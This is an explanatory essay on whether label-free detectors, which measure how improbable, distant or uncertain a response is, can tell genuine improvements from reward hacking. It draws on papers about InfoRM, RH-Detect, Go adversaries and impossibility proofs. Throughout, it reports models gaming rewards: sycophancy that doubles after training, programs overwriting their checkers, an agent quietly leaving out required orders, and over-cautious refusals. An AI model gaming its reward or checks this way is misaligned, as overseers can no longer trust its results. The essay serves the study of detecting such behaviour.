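# Can a detector without human labels tell a better unusual response from one that games the reward?

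## What is the detector being asked to tell apart?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score on a measure of success without doing the task that the measure stands for. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) assembles a benchmark for it from eleven public datasets. The cases range from a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives, because positive words raise the score, to a program that overwrites the function meant to check its answer.

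Language models pick up such habits when developers train them against an automatic score. People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so researchers have looked for a number that a computer can calculate for each response to detect hacks. Many of the candidates measure how unusual a response is compared with what the model wrote before training. Hacks are often unusual, but training is meant to change what the model writes, and an answer better than anything it used to give will probably look unusual too. It is an open question whether any number of this kind can tell hacks from better answers.

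### How reward training works

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), such a model is called a *policy*, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model at this stage is the *reference policy*, from which researchers measure all later change.

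People then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, usually another language model with a last layer that outputs a single number, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

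Finally, developers train the policy to raise the reward model's score. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard objective in this form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response from the new policy π, and π_ref the reference policy. The *KL divergence* measures how much more likely the new policy's responses are under that policy than under the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over those responses and measured in nats. If a policy always gave one response, to which the reference had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000, its KL divergence would be about 9.2 nats (the natural logarithm of 10,000). The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

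The score r is the *proxy reward*. Developers want to raise the *gold reward*, the quality that well-informed human judgment would assign to the response, but training has no direct access to it. The proxy combines many aspects of quality into one number, so very different responses can get the same score. The survey's example is a valid mathematical proof and a completely fabricated argument.

The terms follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and could measure the gold reward, which is the large model's score, at any point. As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the simplest way of optimizing, drawing n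 responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, they fitted the gold reward by d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the β above). Gold reward therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall, and uses *overoptimization* only for the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

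For one fixed reward model, that curve would make distance a roughly useful alarm. But the curve describes a policy's average, and a policy past its peak may still produce some excellent responses. The peak also moves, because the fitted constants change with the size of the reward model, so a distance that is too far for one reward model may be well short of the best point for another. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection, and they point out that some changes to a policy add KL without raising either reward.

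### Unusual is one axis, better is another

*Novelty* is how far a response is from the reference policy's responses or the reward model's training data. An *exploit* is a response whose proxy reward is high because of a flaw in the proxy, while its gold reward is not high. A *genuine improvement* is an unusual response with a higher gold reward than typical reference responses. These definitions use two separate properties, which combine to give four cases.

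| | No better than typical reference responses | Better than typical reference responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Routine answers; exploits the reference policy already produced, such as flattery | Good answers the reference policy already gave now and then |
| **Unusual** | Exploits, if the proxy reward is high; plain failures, if it is low | Genuine improvements |

A novelty signal measures how unusual a response is. It doesn't indicate whether the response is better or games the reward, unless some further fact about the world links novelty to one of them.

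The top left cell contains familiar exploits, which the reference policy already produces. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold on to correct answers when a user disagrees. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a sycophancy rate of 34.1% before any reward training and 67.6% after it. A response that the reference policy gives a third of the time will not stand out as novel. The paper also blames such exploits for the weakness of a rival method that looks for disagreement between reward models, because the reward models share the biases of their training data and so agree on the wrong score.

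The opposite mistake is the *false positive*, a legitimate response that the detector flags as an exploit. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, uses human review to count false positives. The reviewers found, for instance, that the hidden tests had flagged some honest attempts only because the programs failed to generalize.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still wrongly flag the unusual responses that are better. When Quan and colleagues had six commercial language models judge 5,021 responses, the false-positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. These rates are averages over all the clean responses. The benchmark's clean responses came from the same tasks or sources as the hacks, with no preference for ones that were both unusual and good. If genuine improvements made up 2% of a model's clean output,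 a detector could flag every one of them and still have a false-positive rate of 2%.

### Two strange ways to win at Go

Each of the two cells for unusual responses has an example from the board game Go, and people now know which example belongs in which cell.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, and won four. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games between human experts and then improved by playing against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. Reward training follows much the same order, with imitation of people first and optimization afterwards. According to Google's account of the match, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the program's 37th move in the second game. Google Arts & Culture traces the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, which presumably means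 the part of the system that had learned to predict human moves. If so, a novelty detector would produce the same kind of number.

Professional commentators at first took move 37 for a mistake. About a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it, as Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalled on the match's tenth anniversary. (Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game got the same 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win.)

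KataGo, a later program, was the strongest that the public could download when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The best of these adversaries won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions for every move.

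In one typical game, a Go expert on the team found that the adversary made non-standard, inferior moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. In most of the games, that estimate stays above 99% until late, then drops sharply, often a single move before KataGo loses a large group of stones. Against people, the same adversary plays at a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

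If the result against the one opponent is the proxy reward and general strength at Go is the gold reward, then move 37 is a genuine improvement and the adversary's play is an exploit. Yet in a record of those games alone, both would appear as moves that strong human players would hardly ever make, followed by a win. The comparison is a little loose, because the evidence that the adversary's play is strange is an expert's judgment, while the evidence for move 37 is a probability.

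Wang and colleagues test whether an adversary is exploiting KataGo by looking at its record against other players. They would hesitate to call a program an attack if it had simply become better at Go than KataGo, so they look for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Finding this cycle requires games beyond those between the adversary and KataGo.

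### Two letters with the same score

Telling a better unusual response from one that games the reward is harder in most writing than in Go, because most writing has nothing like the rules that settle who won a game of Go.

Suppose a teacher gives a model a page of notes and asks for a letter recommending a former student for a laboratory job. The reference policy nearly always writes a stock letter that calls the student hard-working and a pleasure to teach. After reward training, two other letters appear. One is mostly about a single week from the notes, when the student traced a run of bad results to a mislabelled bottle, told the class that her own earlier report was wrong, and redid the work. It also describes her as slow and explains why this job needs someone slow. The other letter calls her outstanding, exceptional or brilliant in nearly every sentence and mentions no events.

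Suppose the reference policy would write the two letters about equally rarely, and the reward model gives both 2.0, where the average reference letter scores 0. An employer would learn a good deal from the letter about the bottle and nothing from the letter of superlatives. Quan and colleagues would class the superlatives as output style gaming, their category for responses that raise a score through surface features such as keyword density, formatting or length without improving the substance. But any rule that uses only proxy reward and novelty gives both letters the same result. The numbers in this example are invented, but the tie is plausible. Beigi and colleagues reject reward alone as a detector because genuine and exploitative responses can both score highly.

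### What "without human judgment" rules out

To tell the two letters apart, a detector needs more input, most obviously a person's opinions of letters. Researchers' methods fit at least three readings of "free of human judgment", which differ in how much of this opinion a method can use.

The mildest reading of "without human labels" is *no new labels*. Nobody judges the responses being examined, but the detector may have learned from any number of earlier human judgments. The term *label-free signal* is used only in this sense, for a number that a computer calculates for a response without new human judgments of that response. A stricter reading is *no labels at all*, which rules out human judgments of quality everywhere, including in fitting the reward model and tuning the detector. The strictest is *no human choice*, which also rules out the designer's decisions about what to measure and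 where to set the threshold.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that flags hacked responses without anyone reading them, but relies on a reward model trained on two collections of human preference comparisons. It flags a response when, in a space of features inside the reward model, the response lies so far from the reference policy's responses that chance would put it there less than 1% of the time. The researchers did not see the same outliers inside a standard reward model, so the separation depends on a particular way of distilling the human comparisons. They also checked the flags against labels from GPT-4, which worked from a list of common hacking patterns, and found that the responses GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the reference policy's. This is encouraging only to the extent that some of those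 normal responses were real departures in quality, since the detector treats any response far enough from the reference policy's as a hack.

Other detectors rely on people more openly. Beigi and colleagues teach theirs what a genuine response looks like using the responses that people preferred in an existing dataset. The thresholds in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) come from 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, who agreed closely (a Cohen's κ of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The language-model judges in *RH-Detect* needed no additional training, but they were prompted to look for reward hacking, and their makers had trained them with human feedback long before. Most published detectors likewise need no new labels but meet neither of the stricter readings.

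Some measures use no labels at all, such as the probability of a response under a model trained only on raw text. (Demonstrations are a grey area, because a person who writes an example answer is also showing what a good answer looks like.) But the raw-text probability measures only novelty, and the two letters are equally novel, so it can't tell them apart.

No method seems able to satisfy *no human choice*, because even a plain probability requires somebody to pick the model that supplies it. Move 37 was a 1 in 10,000 move by the standard of human players. It might have been quite ordinary by the standard of AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained from random play without any human games. Only a person can decide which standard "unusual" should refer to.

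## What do label-free signals compute, and what have they been tested on?

Most published signals that need no new human judgment measure how improbable a response is under the reference policy, how far it lies from the reference policy's responses in a reward model's internal representations, or how uncertain the reward model's score is.

| Signal | Number for a response y to a prompt x | What supplies it |
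|---|---|---|
| Improbability | −log π_ref(y \| x) | The reference policy |
| Distance | √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)), where s is the reward model's internal representation of y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over reference responses | The reference policy and the reward model |
| Uncertainty | The variance of the scores that the human comparisons still leave possible for y | The data behind the reward model |

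None of these signals is computed from the gold reward. Each can separate exploits from genuine improvements only if the exploits that training produces are more improbable, distant or uncertain than the improvements. Checking this requires a test that includes both kinds of response.

### Improbability under the reference policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy can therefore compute this number for any response in a single pass. The KL penalty in ordinary reward training is closely related to it.

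A response's total improbability under the reference policy depends on its length as well as on how unusual it is. Suppose the policy's own typical responses average about 0.5 nats of improbability per token. A 100-token reply then scores 50 and a 400-token reply scores 200, though both are equally ordinary for their length. Dividing by length fixes this, but the average can then hide one strange paragraph in a long, ordinary reply. Improbability also can't show whether the idea or the wording is unusual.

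Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already treated the search for exploits as an anomaly-detection task. They trained agents on flawed rewards in simulated environments such as traffic control, and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Their detector is given a trusted policy and must decide whether another policy is aberrant. It judges whole policies rather than single responses, but the trusted policy has the same role as the reference policy here. The difficulty is also the same, because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

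### Distance inside a reward model

Miao and colleagues object that penalties on token probabilities hold the policy close to the reference policy's wording, which rules out good responses along with exploits. They used the reward model to build a distance meant to respond only to what people care about.

Their reward model, InfoRM, uses an *information bottleneck*, a technique for compressing an input while keeping whatever helps to predict some target. Let X be the responses that the reward model reads, Y the person's choice between them, and S the compressed representation in between. Training aims to maximise

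I(S; Y) − w · I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of nats by which knowing one variable shortens the description of another, and w is a weight. The term I(S; Y) favours a representation that predicts the person's choice. The term I(X; S | Y) penalises anything else the representation retains about the response, such as its length when length doesn't help predict the choice.

Calculating these quantities exactly is impractical for text, so the researchers optimise a bound on them. The model turns each response into 128 or 256 features, each with a mean and a spread, and a small network converts a random draw from these distributions into the score r. Training maximises log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), the usual reward-model objective, minus w times the KL divergence between the features' distributions and a standard normal distribution. The penalty is zero for a response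 whose features all follow the standard normal, so training moves a feature away from that distribution only as far as this helps predict people's choices.

To detect exploits, the researchers run a sample of reference responses through InfoRM and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their representations. For each new response, they then calculate the *Mahalanobis distance* given in the table above. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for features that vary together. For example, if reference responses have a standard deviation of 2 units on one feature and 0.1 on another, a shift of 1 unit counts as half a standard deviation on the first and ten on the second.

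If the reference representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances from the centre follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. The detector uses this distribution to compute each response's p-value, the chance that a reference response would lie at least as far from the centre, and flags the response if the p-value is below 0.01. With 128 features, the squared distance averages 128 for reference responses and exceeds about 168 for one in a hundred. A typical reference response therefore lies about 11.3 units from the centre, and the detector flags responses beyond about 13.0 units. Even typical responses lie this far out because they differ slightly from the centre on each of the 128 features.

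The *Mahalanobis Outlier Probability* (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses that the detector flags, and Miao and colleagues treat it as the severity of reward hacking. A policy unchanged by training should have a MOP of about 1%. The figure is approximate because they trim the sample to make it look more normally distributed, and they also apply a further mapping to the representations that makes exploits stand out more as outliers.

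### What the InfoRM tests contained

The tests used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, trained policies against them, and examined the policies' responses to prompts from fifteen datasets, including general instructions, safety prompts and questions with false premises. For every model and dataset, the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploits were prominent outliers, while the trained policy's other responses stayed with the reference cluster. During training against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

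Following its prompt, GPT-4 labelled a response an exploit if the response severely repeated itself, refused an ordinary question out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. A fluent but fabricated proof does none of these, so GPT-4 would presumably have labelled it normal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetitive, over-cautious and off-topic responses lie far from the reference cluster, but it provides much less evidence about exploits that a quick reader would miss.

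The labels also have no category for a response that is unusual and better. One far outside the cluster would have appeared in the plots as an outlier with no exploit label. Since the unlabelled responses stayed with the cluster, such outliers were rare or absent. Training may rarely have produced responses beyond the reference policy's range, or the bottleneck may have discarded whatever made them better, if that information didn't help predict the human comparisons. GPT-4 judged the policies better than the reference policy, which suggests that their improvements hardly moved the representation. That is what a detector should do if a developer expects only improvements of that size, but the experiment doesn't show how the detector would treat the language-model equivalent of move 37.

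Some of the study's comparisons suggest that unusualness alone contributed little. Outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably mark exploits, and even in InfoRM only Mahalanobis distance worked. Exploits and normal responses overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response.

InfoRM's representation also captures human preferences imperfectly. On RewardBench, which tests reward models on comparisons unlike their training data, InfoRM built on Llama2-7B picked the better response in 68.7% of pairs, compared with 64.9% for the standard reward model. On Anthropic's comparisons, which resembled the training data, the two models' accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

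### What a penalty on distance gained

Miao and colleagues also used the distance in training, replacing the reward r with r − γD, where D is the Mahalanobis distance and γ sets the penalty's strength. They trained policies on InfoRM's reward with and without the penalty, then compared them by having GPT-4 choose the better response to each test prompt.

They did this in two settings. The main one trained on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The other used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, which lowers the risk of hacking because policies mostly learned their exploits on the harmlessness prompts. The main-setting figures below are for Llama2-7B.

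| Training mix | Test prompts | Penalty wins | Tie | Penalty loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
| Equal | Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| 2:1, lower risk | Harmlessness | 28.5% | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| 2:1, lower risk | Helpfulness | 26.3% | 49.7% | 24.0% |

The penalty's margin was 22.9 points where exploits were most common and 2.3 points where they were rarest, which fits the claim that the penalty works by suppressing exploits. The bottom row is more informative about genuine improvements, because a penalty on all unusual responses would do the most damage where there are few exploits. The penalized policy came out slightly ahead even there, so the penalty probably did not suppress many improvements. But the row would look the same if the policy had produced few unusual improvements to begin with, and the 2.3-point margin could also be the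 sum of a larger gain and a larger loss.

The researchers also compared the distance penalty with a KL penalty on top of the same InfoRM reward, choosing the KL penalty's strength by hand as the best of eight values. On helpfulness prompts, the policy with the distance penalty won between 50.7% and 62.4% of comparisons across the four models and lost between 13.0% and 17.0%. On harmlessness prompts the margin was much smaller (30.0% wins to 24.2% losses on Llama2-7B). So the policy with the KL penalty gave considerably worse answers to the helpfulness prompts, at least in GPT-4's judgment. I think this is the study's best evidence that improbable responses aren't necessarily worse, since a policy free to use wording that was improbable under the reference policy wrote better answers. The result isn't evidence against the distance signal, because training had kept the winning policy close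 to the reference cluster.

Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training early. On two sets of helpfulness prompts, a policy trained against the standard reward model and stopped when MOP rose did better than one trained with the KL penalty.

### Why the sign is a choice

The third signal is the reward model's uncertainty. Human comparisons provide more evidence about how to score some features of a response than others, and where they provide little, many different scores fit the data. Miao and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, their distance measures exactly this uncertainty.

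Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r(y) = θ·h(y), where h(y) lists the features of the response and θ the weights. The comparisons give a best estimate θ̂ and a range of other plausible weights around it, which the theory describes as an ellipsoid:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

Here Σ is the covariance of the features among reference responses and B is a constant. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where reference responses vary a lot, because people have compared many responses that differ in that way. It is wide where they hardly vary. The lowest score that any plausible θ gives to the response is

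θ̂·h(y) − √B · √(h(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(y))

The second square root is a Mahalanobis distance from zero, which the researchers then re-centre on the mean of the reference responses. Penalizing this distance therefore amounts to scoring each response by the worst case that the data allow. Researchers call this *pessimism*, which means lowering a response's reward in proportion to how uncertain or unfamiliar it is. The derivation assumes that the compared responses are independent draws from the reference policy and that the features average zero.

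The ellipsoid is symmetric, so the highest plausible score is the same expression with a plus sign. The comparisons provide no reason to prefer the lower score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both signs from a single starting point (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward training described earlier). They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over scores, and work out which number r̃ training should use in place of r:

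r̃ = ± β log E[e^(±r/β)]

E is the average over the distribution of scores, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. If the distribution is normal with mean m and variance v, the formula reduces to m ± v/(2β).

The plus sign comes from a Bayesian argument in which e^(r/β) is the probability that a response counts as optimal. Averaging this over the possible scores means that a small chance of a very high score raises the result a lot. The minus sign comes from assuming an adversary who replaces the distribution of scores with a worse one, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The adversary's best choice is to shift probability towards the low scores.

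An invented example shows how much the sign matters. Suppose that β is 1 and that ten equally credible estimates of a response's score are eight 2s and two −2s, averaging 1.2. From these same estimates, the plus sign gives an effective reward of 1.78 and the minus sign gives −0.46. Suppose also that the reference policy writes this response as often as an ordinary one that certainly scores 0. The best policy would then write the doubtful response about six times as often as the ordinary one under the plus sign, and about two-thirds as often under the minus sign.

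Hahami and colleagues regard the plus sign as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness isn't a concern, but choose the minus sign to mitigate reward hacking. They assume that uncertain high scores are more often errors than discoveries. This is reasonable when a policy is under strong pressure to find high proxy rewards, because it will also find the reward model's errors. But the assumption comes from general experience with reward hacking, and the uncertainty about a particular response doesn't show whether its high score is an error or a discovery.

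The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It notes that an ordinary reward model outputs one number rather than a distribution, so developers have to construct a distribution, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. The common rules for combining such models are special cases of the formula with the minus sign. Variance estimates from a handful of models are also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

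### From curiosity to caution

Researchers who train agents to explore have long added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because an agent in a large environment may go a long time without any reward. In *random network distillation*, a network with fixed random weights assigns a list of numbers to each state, and a second network learns to predict those numbers on the states that the agent has visited. The second network's prediction error is small on familiar states and large on unfamiliar ones, and the agent receives this error as extra reward. Researchers call this kind of bonus *curiosity*.

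Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract the error instead. They apply it to best-of-N selection, where a reward model chooses among N responses. The fixed network in their version is the lower part of the reward model, and the predictor learns to reproduce its internal features on responses that the language model itself wrote. The rule then selects the response with the highest value of

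r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's features, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor takes prompts and the model's own responses, without any human labels, though the features come from a reward model that people's comparisons had shaped.

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult tasks from other domains (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

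| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

When responses are chosen by the reward model's score alone, accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, and it collapses on BigBench-Hard. The penalty prevents most of this loss. On the two datasets the predictor had not seen, the best rule was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most familiar-looking response. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's spurious preferences, which dominate when the problems are much harder than those it was trained on.

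As with InfoRM, the choice of features mattered. With a random network as the target, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% at the strongest mixed setting, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. Full-sized predictors reproduced the features about twice as accurately as lightweight ones but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well.

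Two examples suggest what the penalty responds to. On one problem, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, step-by-step solution that had a wrong answer and left out the required format for the final number. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first. The researchers think the wrong solution probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required format. If so, a correct solution that used an unusual method and also ignored the format would have dropped too.

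These experiments have a clear gold reward, and they come closer than the InfoRM tests to containing real improvements. On MATH-500 the chosen answer was correct at most 13.6% of the time, so correct answers to many of these problems must have been unusual for the model. But the accuracies measure only the response each rule chose, so they don't show how many exploits the penalty avoided or how many rare correct answers, if any, it passed over.

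The accompanying theorem excludes the second group by assumption. It divides the features of a response into familiar and unfamiliar directions and assumes that the gold reward depends only on the familiar ones, so any score gained in an unfamiliar direction is pure error. The proof therefore doesn't cover a genuine improvement of a new kind, whose gold reward would rise in an unfamiliar direction. With normally distributed features, Yu and colleagues prove that selection with the penalty beats plain best-of-N by a margin that grows roughly as √(log N). Their model doesn't reproduce the collapse in the table, because plain best-of-N keeps improving with N and falls short of the best possible choice only by a constant fraction. They describe the setting as a simplified abstraction, and they suggest that the error used here as a penalty might, as a bonus, encourage language models to explore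 new behaviours during training.

### Changes that do no harm

Outside reward training, a large literature studies the related problem of detecting when a model's predictions have become worse on data that differ from its training data, before anyone has checked those predictions. Many methods compare the new inputs with the training inputs and raise an alarm if they differ. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that such tests also respond to *benign* shifts, in which the inputs change but the model's accuracy hardly suffers.

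One method aims to tell harmful shifts in data from benign ones, for models that classify rows in a table. These models are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which train in advance on millions of synthetic datasets and can then use a small labelled table to predict the labels of new rows without further training. The method keeps a small set of rows with known labels, called the anchor. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to classify the anchor correctly while contradicting the network's earlier predictions on the new batch.

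If the network was confident about the new batch, contradicting itself there interferes with getting the anchor right, so the anchor error stays high. If it was unsure, the two goals hardly conflict and the anchor error falls. The method raises an alarm when the anchor error is lower than usual for batches known to be ordinary. With K such batches for calibration and a test level of α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 6% when α = 5% and K = 99.

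Across 14 datasets, the method matched or outperformed 15 existing detectors on harmful shifts and had the best trade-off on benign ones. The main comparison chose learning rates using data from known shifts, so the guarantee on false alarms does not cover it. The detection theorem applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it, though they found the mechanism the theorem relies on in nine of the ten.

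This signal needs no labels for the new data, yet it tracks harm more closely than novelty, so the two can sometimes be told apart without such labels. It does this by also using the network's own confidence, and it works to the extent that the network is unsure where it is wrong. It would detect little if a reward model confidently overrated a familiar kind of flattery. In these tests, a benign shift is one that leaves accuracy about the same, so the method separates data on which the model does worse from data on which it does about as well. Its alarms also apply to a whole batch, whereas the question about a better unusual response concerns a single answer that is better than anything the reference policy usually writes.

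## Can the signal alone show whether an unusual output is better or gamed?

Suppose a language model answers one prompt thousands of times. The reward model scores nearly every response 0, but about one response in 1,000 is of an unusual kind and scores 10. The basic argument that no label-free signal can show whether these rare responses are better or gamed compares two worlds where this happens.

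In world A, the 10 points are proxy error. The rare responses trigger a flaw in the reward model, and their gold reward is 0, the same as for the other responses. In world B, the 10 points are real quality, so the rare responses have a gold reward of 10. Everything a computer can measure is the same in both worlds: the words of every response, its probability under the reference policy, its proxy score, and the internal states of both models as they process it.

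A detector can be any procedure, however large, that uses these data, and possibly random numbers, to decide whether to flag a response as an exploit.

1. The detector flags a rare response with some probability f. The data are identical in the two worlds, so f is too.
2. In world A the rare responses are exploits, and the detector wrongly passes them with probability 1 − f.
3. In world B they are genuine improvements, and the detector wrongly flags them with probability f.
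4. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A detector that flags 90% of the rare responses catches 90% of the exploits in world A, but it also rejects 90% of the improvements in world B. The best accuracy a detector can guarantee on these responses in both worlds is 50%, the same as random guessing. Collecting more responses doesn't help, because those are also identical in both worlds.

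Even with simple optimization methods, it matters a lot which world we are in. Best-of-1,000 selection picks a rare response whenever one appears among its 1,000 draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. In world B, this raises the average gold reward by about 6.3 points. In world A, it gains nothing, and it does serious damage if the flaw also hides some harm. (The proof works just as well if the rare responses in world A have a gold reward of −10.) Reward training produces rare responses even more often. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^r and rescales, so it writes the rare kind about 96% of the time in either world.

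### The same argument for a whole training run

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used a similar pair of worlds for an agent that moves between states and collects reward. The agent sees only an observed reward, which a sensor fault or software bug may have corrupted. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each world has a mirror image in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts identically in them, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step. Every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall against an agent that knew the true reward) is therefore at least half of the largest possible.

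In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Without more information, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is corrupted. The theorem assumes that any true reward function can occur with any corruption. The researchers don't find the result surprising, because under that assumption the observed reward has no connection with the true one.

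Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a version closer to how developers train current models. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a program, accepts or rejects each response. A hack is a wrong response that the checker accepts. The researchers assume that the checker accepts every correct response. They also assume that the training record contains every prompt, response and verdict, and all of the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other feedback about correctness.

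They show that this record has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are hacks. Any monitor that reads only the record therefore has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't solve the problem, because for any monitor and any accepted response, there is a way to label the responses right or wrong that fits the record, includes hacks, and makes the monitor's verdict on that response wrong at least half the time.

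Their last result is that no correction to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses, because two assignments that fit the record can swap which responses are hacks and which are correct. The limit also applies to regularization, such as the KL penalty, which constrains changes to the policy using only the policy and the checker. If somebody audits an accepted response and reveals whether it is correct, that rules out every assignment that disagrees with the audit.

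Different behaviors can produce the same summary numbers in practice too. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes three scripted episodes in which an agent processes fictional orders and delivery records. All three have the same proxy score, the same true progress and the same gap between them, but one is an honest failure, and in another the agent raised its score by leaving required orders out of its submission. A monitor that only read the agents' reports might well accuse the wrong agent, because the honest failure's report overstates its accuracy, while the gaming agent's report is literally true. But the agents' actions differed, so the match is less complete than the one between worlds A and B. Replaying the actions and repairing the suspected trick was enough to tell the episodes apart.

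### Predictions on unfamiliar data

The same difficulty arises with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) suppose that an observer knows everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. They prove that the observer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about what has changed determine the probability of each label for each input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and no method works for every kind of change.

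In an invented example, a clinic's quick test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and a fifth of its patients are ill. Diagnosing by the test alone is wrong for 18% of patients. In a later month, the share of positive tests rises from 34% to 55%, before anyone knows who is ill. If an outbreak has made half of the patients ill and the test works as before, the error rate falls to 15%. If a positive result still means a 53% chance of illness and the clinic is simply seeing more people who test positive, the error rate rises to 27%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the clinic cannot tell from them whether its diagnoses have become better or worse.

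Statisticians call the outbreak *label shift* and the other case *covariate shift*. Either assumption gives the clinic a definite answer, but the clinic has to know which one applies. Covariate shift also requires that the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones, and a kind of response that nobody has judged before may fall outside it. Even with good assumptions, the amount of data needed can be prohibitively large, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

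### Rewards that fit the same evidence

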